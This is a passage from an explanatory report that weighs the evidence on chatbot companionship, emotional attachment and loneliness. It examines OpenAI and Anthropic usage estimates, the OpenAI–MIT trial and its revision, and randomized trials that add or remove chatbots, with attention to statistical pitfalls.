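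OpenAI also did not break its estimate down by amount of use, so we can't work out the rate among heavy users from it. If all 1.2 million people were among the heaviest 1% of users, 15% of that group would show signs of attachment. If they were spread evenly across all users, 0.15% would. Phang and colleagues' results suggest that the rate is higher than average among heavy users, but not how much higher.

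The share of messages that show signs of attachment is smaller than the share of users who show them because these users also ask about other things. If they send as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages shows these signs (3% divided by 15%). If they send five times as many as the average user, about one in 25 does.

Detection errors distort an estimate more when the condition is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million users are attached in this way. A detector finds 800 of them and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, which adds 999 people. The company would then report a rate of 0.18%, nearly double the true rate, and more than half of the people flagged would not be attached in this way. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases, and warns that its estimates may change materially, but it doesn't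 say how many users it wrongly flags.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites OpenAI's 0.15% figure as evidence that some users have developed, or are at risk of, "pathological emotional dependence". It defines emotional dependence to include intense craving, unhealthy submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. OpenAI did not measure most of these, so the figure is weak evidence of pathological dependence.

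### Did ChatGPT's replies improve?

OpenAI published the estimate when it announced an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. More than 170 clinicians advised on the update. When a user says she prefers talking to the chatbot, the updated model is supposed to encourage her to spend time with people too. OpenAI estimates that in real conversations that suggested emotional reliance, about 80% fewer replies fell short of its guidelines after the update. Clinicians who compared replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their ratings across the sensitive topics they reviewed, so even experts often differ about what a good reply is.

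OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in an automated test rose from about 51% with the old model to 98% with the new one. Language models graded the replies, and OpenAI built the test from cases its existing models handled badly. The old model therefore failed much more often on the test than in ordinary use, and the new model's score mainly shows that OpenAI fixed the faults it already knew about.

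Later tests use a simulated user who responds to the chatbot and tries to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that 96.3% of the model's messages complied with the emotional-reliance policy, down from 99.5% for GPT-5.3 Instant. The drop was not statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model on real users. According to *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, OpenAI ran the mental-health tests for the newer GPT-5.6 models at the lowest reasoning settings because most use happens at those settings.

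These tests measure the chatbot's replies, so they don't change the estimate of how many users are attached. A user who says she has no one else to talk to might still have no one else, even if the model replies perfectly.

### Figures from Claude and from a UK survey

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) applied automated labels to about 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, and classed 2.9% as affective, meaning the user sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual role-play. Most of these were about advice and coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. The count excludes writing tasks such as composing stories. Anthropic notes that it trains Claude to discourage romantic role-play, so use of companion apps may be very different.

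Human labellers agreed with Claude's labels for the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025). The study offers little evidence about heavy users because Anthropic sampled conversations at random over 13 days, and each person in the sample contributed on average no more than 1.15 affective conversations of any one type. Someone who confided in Claude forty times in that period might appear only once and be indistinguishable from a first-time user.

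*People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports a larger figure from another Anthropic analysis, which used a broader category. About 6% of a million conversations asked for personal advice. The main subjects included health, careers and money, and asking whether to take a job doesn't indicate an emotional bond with the chatbot.

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, applied much stricter categories to 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Language models again did the rating, scoring attachment and reliance separately on a four-level scale from none to severe. Moderate attachment means that the chatbot is starting to substitute for a relationship, and severe attachment means that the user's identity has become bound up with it. Severe reliance means that the user can't get through the day without the chatbot. Severe attachment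 and severe reliance each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations, but less often than severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in roughly one in 300. Over 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's, but a one-level difference could still mean rating moderate attachment as severe.

The researchers also looked at conversations that users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe warning signs became more common over that year, particularly after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different people may have started sending feedback, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

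Surveys give far higher figures. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census, before starting an experiment with relationship-seeking AI. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, while only 5% had used products made for companionship. Heavy AI users were reportedly 11 times more likely than others to have used AI for these purposes. Since everyone surveyed had signed up for a study that involved talking to a chatbot, the sample may leave out people who dislike chatbots.

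### Why the figures are so far apart

| Source | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 33% in the past year; 8% weekly; 4% daily | UK adults | Any use for companionship, social interaction or emotional support |
| Anthropic | 2.9% | Claude conversations | Personal advice, coaching, counselling, companionship or role-play |
| Anthropic | Under 0.5% | Claude conversations | Companionship or role-play |
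| OpenAI | 0.15% | ChatGPT users active in a week | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment |
| OpenAI | 0.03% | ChatGPT messages | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment |
| Sharma and colleagues | Between 0.01% and about 0.3% | Claude conversations | Severe attachment (the same range holds for severe reliance) |

The 33% and the 2.9% could both be true of the same people, though they look contradictory. If 100 people each had 300 conversations with a chatbot in a year, they would have 30,000 in total, and 2.9% of those would be 870 affective conversations. If 33 of the people had all 870, they would average about 26 each, or one a fortnight.

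These figures differ in their definitions as well as their units. The UK survey counts someone who once asked ChatGPT how to get over a break-up the same as someone who talks to it every evening. Only the OpenAI and Sharma figures are meant to identify people whose attachment might be a problem, and they are also the smallest. Using the survey as evidence of dependence would therefore greatly overstate the problem. The 0.03% is not a share of people, and treating it as one would understate OpenAI's own estimate by a factor of five.

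### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI has published the prompts for the classifiers in the 2025 study, so other researchers can run them on conversations that people donate, but not on the original three million. For the 0.15% estimate, OpenAI describes the guide in only a sentence and reports no error rates. An outside team would need to see a random sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations to find out how often the system flags one wrongly or misses one it should flag.

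OpenAI also chooses what to count and can change its definition. It says that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones as its methods develop. A lower figure next year, such as 0.10%, could mean that users had become less attached or that OpenAI had narrowed the definition.

Researchers would have to link usage records to a questionnaire to find dependence that users never put into words. Phang and colleagues did this for around 400 people who had chosen to answer a pop-up.

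Changes to the chatbot can also change the measurement, because several of the classifiers score what ChatGPT says. The researchers caution that a version of ChatGPT with a more engaging personality may express more affection regardless of what the user does. If OpenAI trained ChatGPT to stop using pet names, the classifier that detects them would find fewer cases, even if users felt as attached as before.

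## What did the four-week OpenAI–MIT trial show?

The trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI linked usage records to questionnaires for everyone who finished it. It also randomly assigned people to different ways of using ChatGPT to test whether some ways were worse for them than others. Its best-known finding is that the people who chatted most ended up lonelier and more dependent. Participants decided for themselves how much to chat, so this finding doesn't come from the random assignment.

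### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished. They asked each person to chat with GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned how each person would chat and about what.

Participants either typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with an "engaging" voice, which the researchers had instructed to be more expressive. Within each of these groups, some people could talk about anything they liked. Others got a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, which made the chats more like those with a companion app. The rest got non-personal topics, such as how historical events had shaped technology, which made the chatbot more like a general assistant. Combining the three modes with the three kinds of conversation gave nine groups, or "arms".

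Phang and colleagues count 31,857 conversations in the trial, a little over one per person per day. These contained more than 300,000 messages, an average of about eleven per person per day. That is far less use than Ruth's hour and a half every evening, so we may learn little about people like her even from the trial's heavier users.

All nine arms used the same model, and the engaging voice came from written instructions rather than from training towards a different goal. Any difference between the arms would therefore be evidence about voices and topics, not about deployment objectives.

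### What the first version reported

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that at low levels of use, people assigned to voice ended up less lonely and less dependent than people assigned to text. This advantage shrank as use increased, especially with the neutral voice. People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended chats but tended to be less dependent. Among heavy users, non-personal topics were associated with greater dependence.

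It also reported that, at the end of the trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and had less social contact, whatever mode or topic they had been given.

Some personal characteristics went with worse outcomes. People who tended to become strongly attached to others ended up lonelier, and people who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. Women had somewhat less social contact at the end than men. Participants who talked to a voice of the opposite gender reported more loneliness and dependence.

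Fang and colleagues called these analyses exploratory, meaning they looked for patterns rather than testing a prediction made in advance. A search through many characteristics and four outcomes will usually find some links by chance. The link with trust is also hard to interpret because trust in a chatbot can grow along with dependence on it. If Ruth comes to rely on the chatbot in February and says in March that she trusts it, her trust may result from her reliance.

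### The revised version found no effect of the arms

The revised paper has a new title and a different main result. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report that the assigned conditions had no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. They still find that heavier use is associated with worse outcomes.

| | March 2025 version | Revised version |
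|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Voice looked better at low use, with less advantage at high use | No significant effect |
| Topic | Personal topics: slightly more loneliness, a tendency to less dependence. Non-personal topics: more dependence among heavy users | No significant effect |
| Amount of use | Heavier users had worse outcomes on all four measures | Heavier users had consistently worse outcomes |
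| Personal characteristics | Attachment tendencies linked to loneliness; trust in the chatbot linked to dependence | Trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it linked to dependence and problematic use |

Both versions describe 981 people and more than 300,000 messages, so the change is in how the researchers analysed or reported the results. It matters for anyone citing the trial because the researchers randomized only the assignment to arms. Articles based on the March version describe effects of voice and topic that the researchers no longer report as significant.

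It may seem odd that the same people can show an effect of voice in one analysis and none in another. One way this can happen is through an interaction term, which lets the effect of voice depend on how long people chat. A simple model of this kind is:

predicted score = a + b × voice + c × minutes + d × voice × minutes

Here "voice" is 1 for someone assigned to voice and 0 for someone assigned to text, so the difference in loneliness between voice and text users is b + d × minutes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −0.20 and d is 0.04. Voice users would then be 0.20 points less lonely than text users at zero minutes a day, equally lonely at five minutes and 0.20 points lonelier at ten. In a trial where people average about five minutes, the two groups would be about equally lonely overall. A researcher who reported only b, which is the difference at zero minutes, would wrongly conclude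 that voice reduces loneliness.

Testing many such terms also produces false alarms. A model that compares two kinds of voice with text, and two kinds of topic with open-ended chat, has four comparisons between arms. Adding an interaction with duration for each makes eight terms, or 32 across four outcomes. If nothing had any effect, researchers would expect one or two of the 32 to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

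The revised result doesn't rule out an effect of voice or topic. If the 981 people were divided evenly, each mode had 327. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations. On the loneliness scale, that is about 0.17 points, slightly more than one step on one item. Adjusting for people's starting scores would make somewhat smaller differences detectable, but the trial could still easily miss an effect half that size. A comparison between two of the nine arms, with 109 people each, would be even less sensitive. Four weeks may also be too short for an effect to build up.

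The assigned conditions did change how both the chatbot and the participants behaved, according to the revised paper. According to OpenAI's summary, both sides expressed more emotion in personal conversations than in non-personal ones. The trial is therefore a reason not to assume that a chatbot that gets people to talk about their feelings must also be making them dependent.

### Why adjusting for time spent is misleading

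The March version found that voice users were less lonely, less dependent and less prone to problematic use than text users after controlling for how long people chatted. ZME Science's *If you use ChatGPT a lot, this study has some concerning findings* repeated this result and mentioned the control for usage time.

Controlling for time makes this trial's comparison between modes less fair, because the mode affected how long people chatted. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes a day, neutral-voice users 5.56 and engaging-voice users 6.16.

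Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone. Half the participants happen to have a hard month and end it with a loneliness score of 3, while the other half have an ordinary month and end with a score of 2. Both halves had the same scores at the start, so adjusting for starting scores would not distinguish them.

In a hypothetical trial, people having a hard month chat more. In the text group, they chat for six minutes a day, while everyone else chats for three. Talking aloud adds three minutes for everybody, so the figures in the voice group are nine and six. Average loneliness is 2.5 in both groups because the chatbot has no effect on it.

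Among people who chat for six minutes a day, the text users are those having a hard month, with a loneliness score of 3, and the voice users are those having an ordinary month, with a score of 2. Voice therefore seems to make people one point less lonely, but this apparent benefit comes entirely from adjusting for daily use.

The real trial was messier than this example, and a regression uses all participants rather than only those at six minutes. But the regression makes the same kind of comparison, and the bias would make voice look better than text among people who chatted for the same time, which is the direction of the March result.

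Adjusting for time spent with the chatbot can also hide a real effect. If the engaging voice made people lonelier by keeping them talking when they would otherwise have phoned a friend, holding minutes constant would remove that harm from the comparison. The same problem can arise in any study of chatbot design, because a design that gets people to spend more time may do most of its harm that way.

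Fang and colleagues could only estimate the length of text chats, so six minutes of text and six minutes of voice may not be the same amount of use.

It is safer to compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, regardless of what they then did. That comparison gives no good evidence that either is better. To find out what longer chats do, researchers would have to assign chat length as well, for example by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for thirty.

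### Heavier users chose to use it more

Participants were told to chat for at least five minutes, but not everyone did, since the text group averaged less than that. Beyond five minutes, they could chat for as long as they liked. The revised paper makes this clear by describing the heavier users as people who "voluntarily used the chatbot more", but the phrase "effects of extended chatbot use" in its title makes it sound as if the trial assigned the extended use.

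The researchers assigned voice and topic at random, but not the number of minutes, so random assignment doesn't help to identify the effect of minutes. heise online's *OpenAI study* explains "randomized" as meaning that "the participants were selected at random", which is different from random assignment. Selecting people at random makes them more likely to resemble the wider population, but it doesn't help to identify causes.

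Adjusting for people's starting scores solves part of the problem, but a break-up in the second week could still make someone both lonelier and more inclined to chat.

Dependence is even harder to interpret, because a person who feels that she needs the chatbot will use it more. Heavy use is still a sign of who may be in trouble, so a company could use it to decide whom to check on, even if cutting down would not help those users.

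Phang and colleagues also report that the top tenth of users showed more signs of dependence and had less social contact. That group is only about 98 of the 981 participants, so a handful of people having a bad month could heavily influence the result.

The March analysis gives a coefficient of 0.10 for daily duration, meaning that the predicted score rises by 0.10 points for each additional unit of use. The size of the link therefore depends on the unit. If the unit were one minute a day, someone who chatted for 20 minutes more a day than another person would have a predicted score 2 points higher, a difference of more than two standard deviations on any of the four questionnaires. On the loneliness scale, a 2-point rise from the starting average of 2.22 would give 4.22, which is above the maximum of 4.

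Judging from the arithmetic, the unit is more likely to be something larger, such as one standard deviation of daily use. In that case, a person who used the chatbot one standard deviation more than average would score a tenth of a point higher on the five-item dependence questionnaire, a difference too small to notice in a friend. A group's average score would rise by that much if half its members moved up one step on one item.

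The unit also affects what we can learn about time spent chatting by comparing the arms. Random assignment to the engaging voice led users to chat for 1.81 minutes a day more than text users. If each extra daily minute added 0.10 points of loneliness, and the voice had no other effect, they should have ended up about 0.18 points lonelier, a difference the trial would have had a good chance of detecting. If the 0.10 points corresponded to a standard deviation of, say, four minutes, the expected difference would be under 0.05 points, far too small for the trial to detect. In that case, the lack of a difference between the arms leaves open whether spending longer with a chatbot does any harm.

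The researchers decided who used voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so intensity of use is the part of the trial most open to self-selection. ZME Science suggests that people who want emotional connection may be drawn to voice, yet it treats intensity of use, along with people's state of mind at the start, as a cause. heise online stays closer to the evidence and reports that high use correlates with signs of dependence, as Phang and colleagues do in their own summary.

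### Nobody went without a chatbot

All nine arms used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says in its headline that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence". The article mentions the missing comparison group, but that limitation undermines the headline, especially the claim about easing loneliness.

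Loneliness can fall during a trial for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. People may enjoy taking part in a study, or the trial may begin when evenings are dark and end around a holiday. Either would lower scores in every arm. If average loneliness fell by 0.1 points among chatbot users, it might have fallen by 0.2 among people who wrote in a diary for five minutes a day, which would mean the chatbot did worse. A fall in social contact might likewise reflect the time of year.

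Finding no difference between the arms is equally hard to interpret without a group that didn't use a chatbot. Text and voice could both be harmless, or both could increase loneliness about equally.

Dropout adds more uncertainty, since about 61% of those who enrolled did not finish. Some may have lost interest before the chats began, which would do little harm to a comparison between arms. Dropout after people knew their assignment would be more serious. If people having a hard month tended to quit when they had to type but stay when they could talk, the voice group would end the trial lonelier than the text group even if voice had no effect. Those who finished were also willing to chat every day or nearly every day for a month, so their results are a poor basis for predicting how a chatbot affects people who would try it only once or twice.

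The researchers waited a week before measuring dependence, which makes practical sense because someone who has never used a chatbot can hardly say how she would feel about losing it. But people who already used ChatGPT could have answered on the first day, and the delay affects comparisons between the trial arms as well as changes over time.

Suppose everyone would have scored 1.2 for dependence on the first day. In the first week, scores rise to 1.6 among users of the engaging voice and 1.3 among text users, because of the mode they use, and then stay the same. At the end of the trial, the voice users are still 0.3 points more dependent. Adjusting for the score after one week would remove that gap as if the two groups had started with it, so the voice would appear to have had no effect.

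## What happens when people are randomly given a chatbot, or made to stop using one?

Everyone in the OpenAI–MIT trial used ChatGPT. Other trials have given some people a chatbot and others something else to do, and one paid ChatGPT users to stop using it.

### Trials that add a chatbot

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have left old friends behind and not yet made new ones. They randomly assigned each student one daily task for two weeks: texting another first-year student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the students who texted a person were less lonely at the end, while those who texted Sam did no better than those who kept a journal.

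404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and about 2% in each of the other groups. Since students who wrote in a journal improved about as much as those who talked to the chatbot, Sam, the 2% fall is not evidence that the chatbot helped. The percentages are hard to compare with other studies because they depend on where the scale starts. If the average student began at 2 on a scale from 1 to 4, a 9% fall would be 0.18 points. If the researchers scored the same answers from 0 to 3, the average would begin at 1 and the same 0.18-point fall would be 18%.

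Sam ran on GPT-4o mini, with instructions to listen actively and be a friendly, positive companion. It expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can care for someone as well as be cared for.

The human partners had other advantages, though. They met briefly in person before they started texting, and a third of the students in that group exchanged contact details at the end (Petrova, 2026, *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*). So the trial is good evidence that a new student would do better to text a classmate than to text Sam, but we can't tell from it which of the differences between them mattered.

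The researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots make people lonelier. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, and the researchers say that more isolated people, such as some elderly adults, might benefit more. The groups were small, with about 99 students in each if the researchers divided them evenly. A comparison between two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a modest benefit or harm from Sam.

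A longer trial also found that the companion app Replika had no significant effect on loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The 155 people who finished the trial did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week and sent screenshots as proof. The two groups also did not differ significantly in how they felt about their relationships and social lives. This trial was even smaller, and could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more.

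After one week and again after two, Replika users did want company more than people who played word games, averaging about 1.95 against roughly 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. By the end of the third week, the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the result as a stronger desire to connect with other people. But participants rated their agreement with statements such as "I want or need company right now", and someone who had been chatting with Replika for a week might have had Replika in mind. The researchers also compared the groups on five measures at several points, so one or two differences could have appeared by chance.

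People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships with friends and family. Their scores on the separate questionnaire about social life showed no such pattern. The first finding is only a correlation, and someone who enjoys the chats may both see the chatbot as more human and credit it for a good month.

Few newcomers kept chatting once the studies ended. In the week after Li's trial, the share of students who kept talking to their human partner was more than double the share who kept talking to Sam, according to a summary by Metko. Four weeks after the Replika trial, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Fourteen had kept using Replika for at least a few days, and six were still using it, while 40 had kept playing word games.

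Most people therefore don't seem to get hooked on a companion app when they use it for ten minutes a day for three weeks. However, these people had signed up for a paid study and received Replika at random, so they may differ from those who seek it out. Six out of 65 (about 9%) would also be a lot if those six were dependent, but the survey could not show whether they were. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues (2025) that did measure dependence. People encouraged to confide in a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day became more attached to it, but not more dependent.

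### Why relief after a chat may not last

Some experiments find that chatbots reduce loneliness, at least for a few minutes. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after a 15-minute activity. Average loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who talked to a chatbot and by 7.1 among people who talked to another person. It rose by 4.9 among people who sat and did nothing, so almost any activity would look good by comparison.

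Loneliness also fell by 3.1 points among people who watched YouTube, but that fall was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the chatbot works better than YouTube, but a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other don't show that the groups differ, especially when one has 54 people and the other 37.

In a longer experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week and rated their loneliness before and after each session. Another 362 people only rated their loneliness once a day. The chatbot users' average loneliness rating fell from 36.6 before their sessions to 30.7 afterwards. After chatting, they were also less lonely than the comparison group, although the difference was not statistically significant on three of the seven days.

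The scores before each chat are better evidence of lasting change. Judging from the coefficients in the paper, the comparison group averaged roughly 36 over the week, so people with a chatbot were about as lonely before chatting as people without one. Loneliness gradually fell in both groups, which the researchers suggest may be because daily check-ins felt caring. If the relief had built up from day to day, the gap between the comparison group's scores and the after-chat scores should have widened, but it did not widen significantly.

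The results from De Freitas and colleagues and from the Replika trial can both be right, because De Freitas and colleagues asked people how they felt at that moment, while the trial's longer loneliness scale measures how often people feel lonely. Suppose Ruth's loneliness score drops from 37 to 31 during a chat every evening and is back at 37 by the next evening. A researcher who measures her before and after each chat will report a consistent benefit, but one who asks her at the end of the week how often she has felt left out lately may find no change.

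The same pattern appeared in Li's trial. Students were in a less negative mood after texting Sam than after writing in a journal, but they ended the two weeks no less lonely. "Making people feel momentarily happy is not that hard," Li told 404 Media.

How much a chatbot relieves loneliness depends on how it talks. De Freitas and colleagues gave the same language model three sets of instructions and tested each in a single session. A caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a businesslike assistant by 2.1. A chatbot that would only do tasks such as arithmetic and correcting grammar did not reduce it. People were also much more likely to feel heard by the companion. Asking people about loneliness beforehand might have caused the improvement, so the researchers ran another experiment in which they asked only afterwards. The companion's users were again less lonely.

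Relief that lasts an hour can still be worth having. Whether it does harm depends on what people would have done without it. Loneliness pushes people to look for company, so if a chat makes Ruth's evening bearable, she may not call her sister. If so, we would expect people with a chatbot to want company less. Guingrich and Graziano found that, if anything, Replika users wanted it more, though only for a couple of weeks and on a questionnaire that didn't specify whose company.

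### Two weeks without AI

Companionship is a small part of ChatGPT use, but practical use could also affect people's social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this with 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. About 84% said they used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

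Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for two weeks and a comparison group of 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The comparison group stopped for a day so that everyone would be in a study of giving up AI, which the researchers hoped would reduce differences between the groups in expectations and dropout. OpenAI helped pay the participants but, according to the researchers, had no role in designing or analysing the study.

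The table shows how much more each outcome changed in the two-week group than in the one-day group, in standard deviations. The first four rows come from longer surveys and the next three from short daily ones. The last row compares the two groups' loneliness two weeks after the experiment, adjusted for their loneliness at the start.

| Outcome | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
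| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| How often people met others in person | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | 0.053 |
| Number of people they interacted with each day | +0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising | +0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks later | −0.16 | 0.016 |

Stopping had no significant effect on mood or general well-being, during the two weeks or afterwards. According to the paper's abstract, people who stopped spent significantly more time socialising. However, the average difference over the two weeks was not statistically significant; only the day-to-day widening of the gap was.

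The effect on loneliness is small, at 0.10 standard deviations. That would be about 0.08 points on a 1-to-4 scale if scores varied as much as they did in the OpenAI–MIT trial. If the two groups had started equally lonely, a random person from the two-week group would end up less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues think an assistant can displace human contact by doing things people would otherwise ask someone else to do. When they asked people in the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42% described an improvement and about 42% described little or no change. In 8% of the answers, people mentioned turning to others for something they would normally have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. In 9%, they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions.

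The researchers also found that people who were socialising more after a week, or were more satisfied with their social contact by then, tended to be less lonely at the end. That fits their explanation, but they had assigned people to stop using AI, not to socialise. Someone whose mood lifted for another reason might both go out more and feel less lonely.

If Zhao and colleagues are right about displacement, the effect doesn't require a chatbot trained to keep people talking. An assistant trained only to answer questions correctly could replace Ruth's call to her mother about how long to roast a chicken. The trial didn't compare assistants with different training objectives, so it can't show whether those objectives contributed to the effect.

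### Could something else explain the result?

Participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or for two weeks, and they reported most of the outcomes themselves. Someone who goes two weeks without AI, for a study that keeps asking about her social life, may notice conversations she would otherwise have forgotten. The comparison group's single day without AI only partly solves this problem. However, participants did not also report being happier, as they probably would have if they had simply wanted to please the researchers.

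The follow-up gives more reason to be careful with self-reports. Two weeks after the experiment, people from the two-week group reported spending less time on AI than the comparison group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in time, messages or sessions. The records covered only ChatGPT, and logged use varies so much between people that a real difference could be hard to detect. But people may also have exaggerated how much they had cut down, and if so, they may have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt.

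If people did return to using ChatGPT as much as before, lower AI use probably doesn't explain why the effect on loneliness lasted. It could have lasted for another reason, such as friendships they renewed during the two weeks. The estimates are weak evidence that the effect grew between the experiment (0.10) and the follow-up (0.16). The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 and 0.03 to 0.30, which overlap heavily, and 183 of the original participants did not answer the follow-up.

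To join the trial, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and those in the two-week group received an $80 bonus if they did. This excluded anyone unwilling to go two weeks without ChatGPT at that price, so the results may not apply to the most dependent users, who might feel much worse without a chatbot or gain much more from giving it up.

The bonus may also help explain why more people dropped out of the one-day group, whose bonus was less than $6. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, against 74% of the one-day group. The extra dropouts would bias the result if they had done better than the people who stayed. If they made up 12% of the one-day group, they would need to have been about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed to create a false difference of 0.10 in a simple comparison at the end of the experiment. That is a large gap,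 so dropout could explain part of the effect but probably not all of it. Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out.

Among people who completed the final survey, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group avoided AI for their full assigned period. The main analysis keeps people in their assigned groups whether or not they complied, which preserves the benefit of random assignment. If stopping does reduce loneliness, lapses in the two-week group would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of stopping completely.

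The trial's weakest point is probably its statistical power. The researchers recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times what they found. Measuring the same people repeatedly made the estimate more precise than a single comparison would have. Even so, if the true effect is 0.10, a trial with this precision would reach significance only about 60% of the time. When a trial has low power, estimates that reach significance tend to be too large, because smaller estimates miss the threshold.

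Zhao and colleagues had planned to compare only the scores at the start and end, but switched to a method that used every survey. They report that a version of the simpler comparison gave estimates of similar size, which supports the direction of the effect, but a similar estimate with less precision could still fall short of significance. The p-value of 0.028 for loneliness is also not corrected for the two other primary outcomes, mood and well-being. Leaving it uncorrected is defensible because the researchers had registered a separate prediction about loneliness in advance, but a standard correction for all three outcomes would raise it to about 0.08. A larger trial that keeps to its original plan would be more convincing than further analysis of this one.

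### Why stopping may not undo what starting did

Stopping ChatGPT use may not reverse the effects of starting, so the trial doesn't establish that ChatGPT had made these people lonelier by 0.10 standard deviations.

Making someone stop using a chatbot can reduce their loneliness even if starting to use it didn't make them lonelier. Suppose Ruth switches from a cookbook to a chatbot for recipes, which doesn't affect how lonely she is, and gives the cookbook away. She then joins a trial that requires her to stop using the chatbot. With no cookbook, she calls her mother for a recipe, and they talk for an hour, which makes her less lonely.

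A trial of stopping can also understate the harm a chatbot has done. Suppose the chatbot did lead Ruth to stop calling her sister, which raised her loneliness score from 2.0 to 2.4. After two weeks without the chatbot, she has had one slightly awkward phone call with her sister, and her score is 2.3. The trial would show a benefit of 0.1 points from stopping, a quarter of the harm. A relationship can take longer to repair than it took to weaken, and her sister may have got used to not hearing from her.

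Stopping can also temporarily disrupt people's work or studies, which could hide a benefit to their social lives. People new to chatbots may enjoy using one for the first few days and then get bored. A two-week trial of either kind may mostly measure how people adjust.

The effect of stopping may depend on how long someone has used a chatbot. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, stopping reduced loneliness more, relative to the comparison group, among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. The daily time people reported spending with AI made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT becomes part of how people organise their lives over months or years, so removing it changes more. After a year of using the chatbot for only 20 minutes a day, Ruth may have stopped asking colleagues for help.

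But people chose when to open an account, so early adopters may differ from later ones in their jobs, age or number of friends. Daily use is also hard to estimate from memory, and errors in those estimates would make any link with loneliness harder to see. The result is a reason not to assume that the heaviest users have the most to gain from stopping, but it doesn't show that amount of use is irrelevant.

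The trials that added a chatbot don't contradict the one that took it away. Li's trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of 0.10 standard deviations. A simple comparison would need about 1,570 people in each group, roughly 16 times as many as in Li's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The trials also changed different things. Li gave students a supportive companion for a few messages a day and changed nothing else, while Zhao and colleagues took away tools that people already used for work, shopping and advice.

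Zhao and colleagues argue that as people who have never used AI become harder to find, researchers will have to rely more on experiments that ask users to stop. These experiments miss anyone who refuses, but researchers can study some of those people when a product change takes a chatbot away from all its users at once.

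## What happens to users over months and years?

None of those trials lasted more than five weeks, and a friendship can take longer than that to fade. Researchers have mostly used panel studies to follow people for a year, and have tried to work out whether loneliness or chatbot use came first.

### How a panel study tests which came first
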